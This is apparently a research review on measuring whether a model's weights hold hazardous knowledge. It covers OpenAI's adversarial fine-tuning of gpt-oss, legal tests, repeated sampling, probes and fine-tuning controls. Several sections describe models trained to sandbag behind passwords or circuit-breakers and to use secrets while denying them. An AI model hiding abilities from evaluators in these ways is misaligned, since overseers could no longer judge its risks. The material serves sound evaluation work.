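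It also has problems as a guide to releases. The alternatives include other models, so each developer can treat the latest release as its baseline and go slightly further. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, warn that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels this way without any single step standing out. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the increase over what exists. The alternatives are also hard to compare on one scale, because someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model in private may spend more than someone who asks a specialist, but runs less risk of discovery.

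For possession, it is better to compare the model with a similar one that never learned the content, as the definition already does. In an invented example, a team spends $2,000 on fine-tuning to get a model to perform a hazardous procedure. The same team would need $400,000 to bring the comparison model to the same level, mostly to find and prepare material on the subject. The $398,000 difference is a measure of what the weights contributed.

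This comparison also limits how much effort can count. If a budget is large enough to get the result from the ignorant model too, success with that budget is no longer evidence of possession. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood about 300 million tokens of training on biothreats, which gives a rough idea of the limit for models of their size. If a much smaller run succeeds on a comparable unfiltered model, it has probably drawn on knowledge the model already had.

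### What rules and company frameworks require

Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake produced the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

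Developers that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in their evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), their methods must minimize under-elicitation and deception by the model, and must match the capabilities of potential misusers and the setting in which people will use the model. Elicitation methods include fine-tuning, adding tools, prompt engineering and changing the computing time per question.

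This standard is fairly generous and will become more demanding as methods improve, but it doesn't fix a budget. The words "at least state-of-the-art" apply whoever the misuser is, so they should rule out the argument that a developer worried only about novices can match their capabilities by testing with simple prompts.

Company frameworks lean toward realism. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. The framework's tests, as quoted by Zhang, aim to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", adjusted to the access those actors are likely to have. OpenAI listed sandbagging among its research categories, for which it was still developing threat models and advanced evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI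 To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, so this wording may change.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, describes attackers in some detail. In Zhang's excerpts, they range from people with an undergraduate science degree to, for novel weapons, moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It is less clear how firmly the policy binds Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls version 3.0 a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. By August 2026 Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

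Descriptions of the attacker vary widely across the twelve developers in Zhang's survey. Magic assumes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker at all. Two developers could therefore both claim to test against realistic attackers and still reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish powerful open models, have mostly not made such disclosures.

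### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it was preparing to release, against a much more specific attacker. Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI considered this measure useful but flawed, because attackers can alter the released version. Before the release, they therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

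Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's best methods. It first rewarded compliance through reinforcement learning, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% while preserving the model's general abilities. For biology, it then trained the model on specialist question sets and on searching the web. For cybersecurity, it used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string.

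Fine-tuning had a large effect on some biology tests. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was one point better than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, on one of the team's biology tests and worse on the rest. In further tests with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

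After cybersecurity training, scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model failed the simulated network attacks without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts in private, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

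According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model didn't reach High capability in either field even after this fine-tuning, and OpenAI released the model.

The study is a good example of how to specify an extractor, since critics can see the assumed budget and dispute it. But it measures what an attacker could make from the weights rather than what the weights already contained. The team added biology data and web access, and attributes the gains partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to increased ability. The results are therefore suited to a decision about a danger threshold, but would not support a claim about whether the original model had any particular knowledge.

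An attacker might also get further than Wallace and colleagues, who acknowledge that their training sets were small and their supporting software simple. They didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered from the model's original training data. However, they probably overstated what gpt-oss would add to other open models, because they didn't fine-tune those models and so underestimated them. OpenAI was judging its own product throughout, and SecureBio's involvement is only a partial check.

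The results don't carry over to newer open models, some of which are far more capable. Zhang reports that a DeepSeek model from December 2025 outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues called for developers to require worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning before any open-weight release. They describe the recent staged release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, access then widened, and the full weights came out after the safety evaluations. Staging gives evaluators time, but their findings still depend on how hard they try to extract hazardous content.

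### Three legal tests for other content

Courts and regulators have had to decide when a model contains copyrighted works or personal data. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London considered in November 2025 whether the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, the judge held that an infringing copy must at some time have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, and that the model had never done so. This test depends on storage and does not consider whether anyone could extract the work. Getty has appealed, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* says the Court of Appeal hearing is due in the week of 9 November 2026.

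A week after the London judgment, a regional court in Munich ruled the other way in GEMA v OpenAI, a case brought by a German music-rights society over song lyrics. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine songs too closely to be a coincidence. The court concluded that the weights contained fixed copies of the lyrics, even if only as probabilities. The ruling was not final when issued, because OpenAI could appeal.

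In the Munich case, an ordinary user could extract the lyrics with an easy prompt, so lyrics that came out only after fine-tuning would be harder to judge. The two courts also had different evidence, because the Munich judges could reason from outputs that matched the lyrics, whereas Getty had dropped its claim about outputs. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty said it dropped the claim because Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question.

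In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract that data from it, either directly or through queries. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can reach.

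This is the closest of the three to a definition based on extraction, because it depends on who has access and how much effort is plausible. But which means are "reasonably likely" varies with how badly someone wants the content. Few people would spend a million dollars to recover a stranger's address from a model. Wallace and colleagues, however, assumed that an attacker might spend that much to make a model more dangerous.

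## Testing without changing the weights: questions, repeated sampling and internal probes

Once an evaluator has decided whose access and how much effort to count, it makes sense to start with the easiest tests, which don't change the model's weights. The evaluator can question the model, reword the questions, draw many answers to the same question, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity. Anyone who can send the model text can do the first three, but training the classifier requires access to the weights or the developer's help.

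### Direct questions and changes of wording

A correct answer to a direct question is good evidence that a model has the knowledge if the answer was hard to guess and the question didn't give it away, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines what models lose when developers fine-tune them on a specialist subject. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz outside that subject, exactly correct answers fell from 65% to 44% after fine-tuning, but scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. Because the tests cover different facts, these results only suggest that the model still had the knowledge it could no longer recall.

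Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, made the comparison on the same facts. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and tested 13 models, sampling eight answers per question. Let g(q) be the share of correct answers to question q. Their two definitions are:

- A model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two questions that include the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact, cut off before the answer.
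- A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four ordinary questions about it, which vary in wording and direction.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall a quarter to a third of them. When a model like these gives a wrong answer about an encyclopedic fact, it usually has the fact encoded but didn't recall it in response to that question. Hazardous details are mostly rarer than anything on Wikipedia, so the 95–98% range may not apply to them.

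Calderon and colleagues found that rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. They compared overall distributions of scores, so their result may be compatible with the evidence that models answer paraphrases inconsistently. A new wording could make a model miss some facts and get as many others right. Asking about a hazardous fact in several ways is still worthwhile, because one correct answer is enough to show that the model can produce it.

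Other changes had clearer effects. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. With multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so a list of options can reveal an association that open questions miss. When allowed to reason before answering, the reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't directly recall, compared with 5–20% of facts they didn't encode. The gains were largest for rare facts. Evaluators should therefore leave reasoning on, although a model may then deduce a guessable answer rather than recall it.

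Asking all these variations takes fairly little effort, and if a model fails every one, ordinary users probably won't get the fact by asking. But if someone has trained the model to avoid the subject, these failures are only weak evidence that the fact is missing from the weights. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) examined a model whose WMDP biology score had dropped to 26%, about chance level, after unlearning. Given a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. It Scored low because it avoided the four real options, which could happen whether the knowledge was absent or suppressed.

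### Correcting a score for guessing

Suppose an unlearned model takes an invented test of 157 four-option questions. A guesser would average 25%, with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 157) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of guessers would therefore score between 18% and 32%. A score of 29% is no evidence that the model knows anything, but it is also what one would expect from a model that knows eight answers and guesses the other 149. If those eight are the dangerous ones, the test has missed what matters.

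If a model knows a share a of the answers and guesses evenly among m options on the rest, its expected score s is a + (1 − a)/m. Rearranging gives the standard correction for guessing:

a = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Li and colleagues' unlearned model scored 31.2% on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, 6.2 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The standard error on a test that long is 1.2 points, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. The correction for guessing gives a = 8%, or about 105 known answers.

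That figure is right only if a model without the knowledge guesses evenly among the options, and on WMDP such a model could score higher by favoring the longest one. A better baseline is how a similar model that never learned the subject scores on the same questions.

### Drawing many answers

Because most programs pick tokens partly at random, the same question can get different answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that evaluations of unlearning nearly always take the likeliest token at every step, and so see only one answer. They drew 200 answers to each question instead. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k. If each answer is simply right or wrong, this is the same as pass@k, and when c of n sampled answers are right the estimate is

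leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With an invented 4 right answers in 200, someone who draws 50 has a 69% chance of seeing at least one.

The results of repeated sampling depend heavily on the sampling settings. One setting, top-p, restricts each choice to the most likely tokens, which together make up a share p of the probability. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that on one set of questions, leakage barely rose with p at 0.2, even over 128 answers. An evaluator using such a narrow setting may collect nearly the same answer 128 times and wrongly conclude that the test was thorough.

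Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, propose that a model has latent knowledge of a fact if at least one of 50 sampled answers is right. They applied this criterion to the code numbers that medical and genetic catalogs assign to their terms, using a version of Llama with 8 billion weights. It is far easier to meet than a criterion that requires a majority of eight answers to be right. A fact that a model states in 10% of its answers has a 99.5% chance of meeting the first criterion and about a 0.04% chance of meeting the second.

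They then fine-tuned the model on 800 medical terms and their codes. The model learned the latent facts after an average of 2.9 passes through the data and the others after 11.4. After 20 passes it had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the rest, although the paper's discussion section gives 100% and 60%. The training data contained all 800 codes, so learning them is no evidence that the model possessed them earlier. The difference in speed is better evidence that the criterion detects something already in the weights.

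A second experiment is more relevant to possession. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the model on 400 genetic terms, then tested it on 379 others that it had previously got wrong. Only 22 ever became correct, mostly from the 40 or so that had met the latent criterion. After adjusting for how often the codes appear in the literature, latent facts became correct at about 14 times the rate of others, with a wide uncertainty range (4 to 43). But even if all 22 had been latent, the model would never have got nearly half of the latent group right, so one right answer in 50 makes later recovery more likely but not reliable.

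### When fifty guesses are enough

A generous criterion also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. If N answers are equally likely, the chance that k random guesses include the right one follows from the pass@k formula, with p = 1/N. With 20 possible answers, 50 guesses include the right one 92% of the time, so a model guessing at random would meet the one-in-50 criterion for nearly every fact. With 1,000 possible answers the chance is about 5%, which would still produce about ten false positives in a hypothetical test of 200 facts. Requiring at least seven correct answers in 50 cuts the false-positive rate to about 1% in the first case, and requiring at least two cuts it to about 0.1% in the second. Lucky guesses had little effect on Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's results, because the genetic catalog lists 39,354 terms. Guessing uniformly among them would have produced about half a latent fact among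 the 379 on average, and they found about 40.

Real models don't guess evenly, so the arithmetic is only a first check. Reisizadeh and colleagues had a better check for a set of questions about fictitious authors, because they could compare the unlearned models with a model retrained without those facts. The table shows how often at least one answer implied the correct answer.

| Model | One answer | Best of 128 answers |
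|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the facts | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |

The retrained model, which never learned the facts, still gave a matching answer to 62% of the questions within 128 attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. Their comparison supports this for NPO, which leaked more than the retrained model, but not for LoUK or BLUR-NPO, which leaked less. Those two methods may still leave the facts in the weights without sampling recovering them.

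With the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, the model leaked on only 4.1% of the questions when it answered each one 128 times. They count this as success, but the rate is far below what a model that didn't know the answers would produce by chance. The model may have learned to avoid the whole topic, or to avoid the correct answers in particular. In the second case, its weights would still contain information about those answers, just as a model that always picks the wrong one of two years reveals the right one.

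If none of n independent samples contains the right answer, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's chance of giving it is below about 3/n. This limit is 6% after fifty failures and 0.3% after a thousand. It applies only to the prompt and settings used, so a password-locked model, trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, could fail every time without the password and still answer correctly with it.

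### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these states, such as whether a proposed answer is correct. The probe can detect a distinction that never affects the model's output.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure how much more a model holds internally than it expresses. They define knowledge relative to a scoring method S, which rates how likely an answer is to be correct. For a question q, they pair every correct answer a with every plausible wrong answer b and count how often S rates the correct one higher:

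K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)

A K of 1 is perfect, and random scores would average one half. External scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external one, by a statistically significant margin.

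Gekhman and colleagues give the example of a question about which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma, one of the three models, ranked three of the eight correctly by the probability of producing each answer. It ranked five correctly when they asked it to judge each answer and used its probability of saying "correct". The probe ranked all eight correctly.

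The full study used versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion weights, and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the true answer if it hadn't come up. They compared a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, with three external methods.

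The probe gave a higher K than the best external method for every model and subject. The average relative gap was 40%, which would, for example, raise a K of 0.5 to 0.7. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Even a large sample of answers can therefore miss a correct answer that a probe can identify from the hidden states.

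The definition compares the probe with every possible external method, and nobody can try them all. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model would state some apparently hidden knowledge if the prompt resembled the training text in which the fact first appeared. If so, a customer with the right prompt could get those facts out of the weights without seeing any hidden states.

A good probe result shows only that the model can recognize a correct answer among candidates, a limit that Hongler and colleagues noted for implicit knowledge. When Gekhman and colleagues had the probe choose among the model's sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the correct answer to the list.

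### Tests that supply the answer themselves

Prompts and probes can both produce right answers that didn't come from the model. A leading question can do this, so if a model agrees that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the evaluator should check whether it also agrees to 1949. The same problem can arise when a program searches for the prompt that gets the most right answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the concern that such searches exploit regularities in the facts used to tune them. For example, if 60% of a set of organizations dated from 1948, the search could find a prompt that makes any model reply "1948" to every question. That prompt would score about 60% even on organizations from the set that weren't used in the search. Evaluators could detect this by running the prompt on a model that never learned the dates.

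A probe can store answers in its own weights. If it was trained on the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, its correct verdict on that fact may come entirely from the probe and not from the model. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained their probe on 2,000 questions outside the test set and removed overlaps, including marriages that appeared in both sets with husband and wife swapped. They also used mostly questions that the model had answered correctly, because they warn that the probe might otherwise learn to detect whether the model knows a subject without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

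Keeping the facts separate doesn't stop a probe from using clues in the wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests for this with probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama's hidden states was right 94% of the time, while a classifier based only on which words appeared in the request was right 83% of the time. On requests with misleading wording, the probe was right 60% of the time and the classifier 39%. The hidden states contributed something beyond the wording, but much less than the 94% suggests.

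The same problem affects multiple-choice tests. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one probe to find the true answer and another to predict the option the model will choose. It treats the first probe's success as a sign that the model possesses the knowledge. If the longest option is often right, a probe could succeed by learning to detect length.

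*Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, applying a probe to the hidden states of a different model given the same question. If this probe does as well as the one applied to the model under test, the result is not evidence of anything specific to the model under test. For hazardous knowledge, the most useful second model would be one trained without data on the hazardous subject.

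### Models that use a fact and deny it

Evaluators can check these methods on models whose secrets they already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to act on information while denying that they had it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, a second followed an encoded instruction, and a third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender. The researchers confirmed that the models used their secrets in other tasks, then tested whether various techniques helped a smaller model, acting as auditor, guess those secrets.

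The most effective techniques needed no access to hidden states. When the model continued a partly written conversation instead of answering a question, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender, but less often for the secret word. Methods that read the hidden states helped less, and worked best when the model was using its secret in ordinary conversation. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same methods to the original models, which didn't have the secrets. This gave the auditor almost no help, except that one original model could already partly decode the instructions.

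When someone asked directly for the secret, it was detectable in the model's hidden states in only some of the replies. A model can refuse without computing a representation of the secret, which leaves nothing for a probe to detect. A negative probe result during a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the weights don't contain the secret.

These secrets were simple, and each came from a single round of fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the experiment, the training left traces that made one of the secrets unrealistically easy to read from the hidden states. The researchers had to mix in unrelated conversations to remove those traces. Hazardous knowledge from ordinary training could be harder to find.

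Failed probes are inconclusive for other reasons too. The evaluator may have chosen the wrong layer or the wrong point in the text. A linear probe can miss a fact that the hidden states encode nonlinearly, which is why *Masked by Consensus* repeats its experiments with non-linear probes. Gekhman and colleagues needed only one working probe to show that hidden knowledge exists, and they don't claim to have found the best one. Even if every possible probe failed on every input, the weights could still hold facts that don't appear in the hidden states until further training changes how the model uses its weights.

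## Testing by fine-tuning: recovered knowledge against newly taught knowledge

Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that questions and probes miss, because it changes how a model uses its weights. But it also adds information to those weights, so a correct answer afterwards may come from the original training or from the evaluator's examples. Suppose a model scores 25% on a four-option virology test, the score expected from guessing, and then scores 70% after an evaluator fine-tunes it on a thousand virology questions. The model may have already had the knowledge, it may have learned virology from the thousand questions, or both.

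The difference matters because an attacker may need only a few examples to elicit an ability the model already has, but must collect the hazardous material before teaching it a new one. An attacker who can collect that material has less need of the model.

### Controls for teaching

The most direct control is to keep the tested content out of the training data. For facts that can't be guessed, it is enough to score the model on held-out facts, as Deeb and Roger do in their retraining test. Recovered skills are harder to separate from newly taught ones, because training on some chemistry calculations may also make a model better at others it hasn't seen.

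Another control is to give the same fine-tuning to a comparison model that never learned the content. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They fine-tuned models until the models could no longer predict stories with a twist, then trained them on such stories again. These models relearned the ability from far fewer examples than a control model needed, and ended with a lower loss. The speed of relearning suggested that the models had kept much of the ability, even though their behavior had suggested it was gone.

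In a hypothetical test with both controls, two models start at 25% on held-out questions and receive the same 200 training examples. Afterwards the tested model scores 70% and the comparison model 31%. The comparison model's six-point gain is an estimate of what the examples taught, so most of the tested model's 45-point gain probably came from its original training. If the comparison model had reached 68%, the examples would explain nearly all of the tested model's gain, and the test would be poor evidence that it already possessed the knowledge. If both models had stayed at 25%, the evaluator would have learned little, since a different fine-tuning method might have worked.

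Good comparison models are rare, because making one means training a model from scratch on filtered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. An evaluator without one has to use another model, which may learn more slowly just because it is weaker in general. The evaluator can check this by teaching both models a harmless subject that neither knows. If the tested model learns that faster too, its speed in virology is weaker evidence that it is recovering knowledge it already had.

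The evaluator can also keep the training budget small. The answers to 100 four-option questions contain at most 200 bits in total, which is far too little to teach a model virology but enough to teach it one fact. Evaluators therefore still need to test the model on facts held out of the training data. A small budget can also fail to elicit what the model already has, so evaluators need to know how much fine-tuning is usually needed to elicit knowledge.

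### Password-locked models

To find out how much fine-tuning is enough, researchers need a model with an ability they know is there. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by hiding abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned each model on two sets of examples, which can be written as

D = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

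where x is a problem. The strong answers mostly came from a version of the model that they had first trained to do well at the task, and the weak ones from a smaller model. The finished model performs well when the password is in the prompt and imitates the smaller model otherwise. Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, presumably so that the model wouldn't unlock for just any odd sentence.

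The models had about 7 billion weights. The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could attribute any shortfall to the elicitation method.

On the three tasks that require long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer is less informative than a full solution and easier to memorize. Evaluators who test hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions should therefore allow for hundreds of training examples, and shouldn't treat failure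 after ten as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

The unlocking also spread beyond the training examples. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, and demonstrations of either programming or mathematics helped with the other when a model was locked on both. This usually worked even when each domain had its own password, although results varied between MMLU subjects and locks with several passwords were already weaker. This transfer is good evidence of elicitation, because a few mathematics solutions are unlikely to teach a model to program. It also suggests that an attacker might unlock a hazardous ability with examples from a harmless subject.

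Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model. The locked models then did better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they did with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap. This is a problem wherever people can't supply good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues say this limitation weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

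An evaluator who can't produce good answers may still be able to recognize them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with reinforcement learning. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code criticism if the locked model's ordinary answers started out good enough. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because there were too few correct solutions to reward. A model that produced random tokens without the password never improved.

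Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning could unlock models that had the lock from the start of training, though these needed two to four times as many examples as models that got it later. The models were very small (18 million weights) and applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. At least for toy models, this partly answers the objection that a lock added by fine-tuning is superficial, so fine-tuning removes it easily.

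These experiments don't show that other hidden knowledge will be as easy to elicit. The researchers had trained the models to do well at the task when given the password, which may have made the strong behavior unusually easy to recover. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training or because of their own reasoning. A prompt containing the password could also elicit every locked ability in these experiments. A good unlearning method might leave behind knowledge that no prompt can elicit, and recovering it could take much more fine-tuning.

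### A lock on the model's internal activity

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a harder test using circuit-breaking, which trains a model's internal activity as well as its output. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes how researchers start with a password-locked model and train its hidden states to differ when the password is missing, on the assumption that this makes the lock harder to break.

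Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models and on circuit-broken ones. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the true ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning could elicit the circuit-broken model's hidden ability. Combining techniques seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the access it requires.

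Their results show that evaluations relying on multiple-choice tests can mislead. An evaluator who found that prompting revealed everything on such a test would naturally have concluded that prompting was enough for this model, but it wasn't enough on the programming task. To find out whether a model can write out a long hazardous procedure, evaluators should therefore test the elicitation method on harmless tasks of similar length.

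Researchers still use both kinds of locked model to test new techniques, but a fair test can't rely on the password, because an evaluator who knew it would have no need for elicitation. The method in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* requires examples of the model performing honestly. To get them without the password, the researchers supply the opening of the model's reply, which partially recovers the hidden ability without any training, and use the result as a stand-in for honest behavior.

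### Fine-tuning only a few weights

Evaluators can limit teaching by restricting how much of the model may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), by Donoway and colleagues, does this by choosing a small number of weights at random, training only those, and leaving the rest fixed. It measures the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

recovered share = (s_k − s_0) / (s_full − s_0)

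Here s_0 is the score before fine-tuning, s_k is the score after training k weights, and s_full is the score after training all the weights. In a hypothetical case where full fine-tuning raises the score from 30% to 80%, a recovered share of one half would mean that s_k is 55%.

Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As more weights were trained, the share recovered followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, and models of different sizes and families, including reasoning models.

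So few weights can't hold much information. At 32 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. If changing them lets a model answer questions across a whole subject, nearly all the knowledge behind those answers must already have been in the other weights. The case is weaker for the 95% figure, because ten thousand weights could hold 40 kilobytes, enough for a short manual.

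The other controls are still needed even with the smaller figure. "Up to 50%" is the top of the range, and some of the gap may come from the model learning to answer in the right format. And 400 bytes is plenty of room for one hazardous fact if the training examples contain it.

### Counting the bits that a model absorbs

Most of these tests compare how much training different models need. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in bits. Excess description length (EDL) measures how much generalizable information a model absorbs during fine-tuning, meaning information that helps with new questions as well as those it trained on.

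To calculate it, the evaluator records the model's loss on each training example just before the model trains on it for the first time. For example i, with question x_i and correct answer y_i, the loss is

ℓ_i = −log₂ P(y_i | x_i, θ_{i−1})

where θ_{i−1} is the weights after training on the previous examples. As with V-entropy, a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one of 93% costs 0.1 bits. Training may then continue for more passes through the data. When it ends, the evaluator measures the average loss on new questions of the same kind, L_test. With n training examples,

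EDL = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n) − n × L_test

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with an example in which Alice sends Bob the answers to a list of questions. Bob already has the questions, and both have identical copies of a model. Alice sends each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an answer that the model expects takes few bits. Both then train their copies on that answer before moving to the next. The sum of the losses is the length of the whole message. The second term, n × L_test, is the number of bits needed to send the same number of new answers with the finished model, and subtracting it from the sum gives the amount of information the model absorbed.

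Here are three invented models, each fine-tuned on 100 examples:

| Loss on successive examples | Sum of losses | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.2, then 0.1 on the other 98 | 11 bits | 0.1 bits | 1 bit |
| Falls evenly from 1.0 to 0.1 | 55 bits | 0.1 bits | 45 bits |
| Stays at 1.0 | 100 bits | 1.0 bits | 0 bits |

The models with EDLs of 1 bit and 45 bits perform alike before fine-tuning and alike after it, so testing only at those two points wouldn't distinguish them. But the 1-bit model needed only a couple of examples, which suggests that it already had the ability. The 45-bit model was still improving at the end, so it seems to have been learning something new.

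The model with an EDL of zero learned nothing that helps it answer new questions. Donoway and colleagues show that the expected EDL is zero when the training answers are random, however long the training lasts, because a model can memorize random answers but can't use them to predict others. The expected EDL is also zero when the answers are unguessable facts that the model hadn't already learned. A low EDL is therefore evidence of elicitation only if performance on held-out questions also improved a lot.

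One example can be enough to bring out an ability that a model already has. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several reasonable answers, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model that can add may not be able to tell which kind of answer the user wants, and a single example shows this without teaching the model to add.

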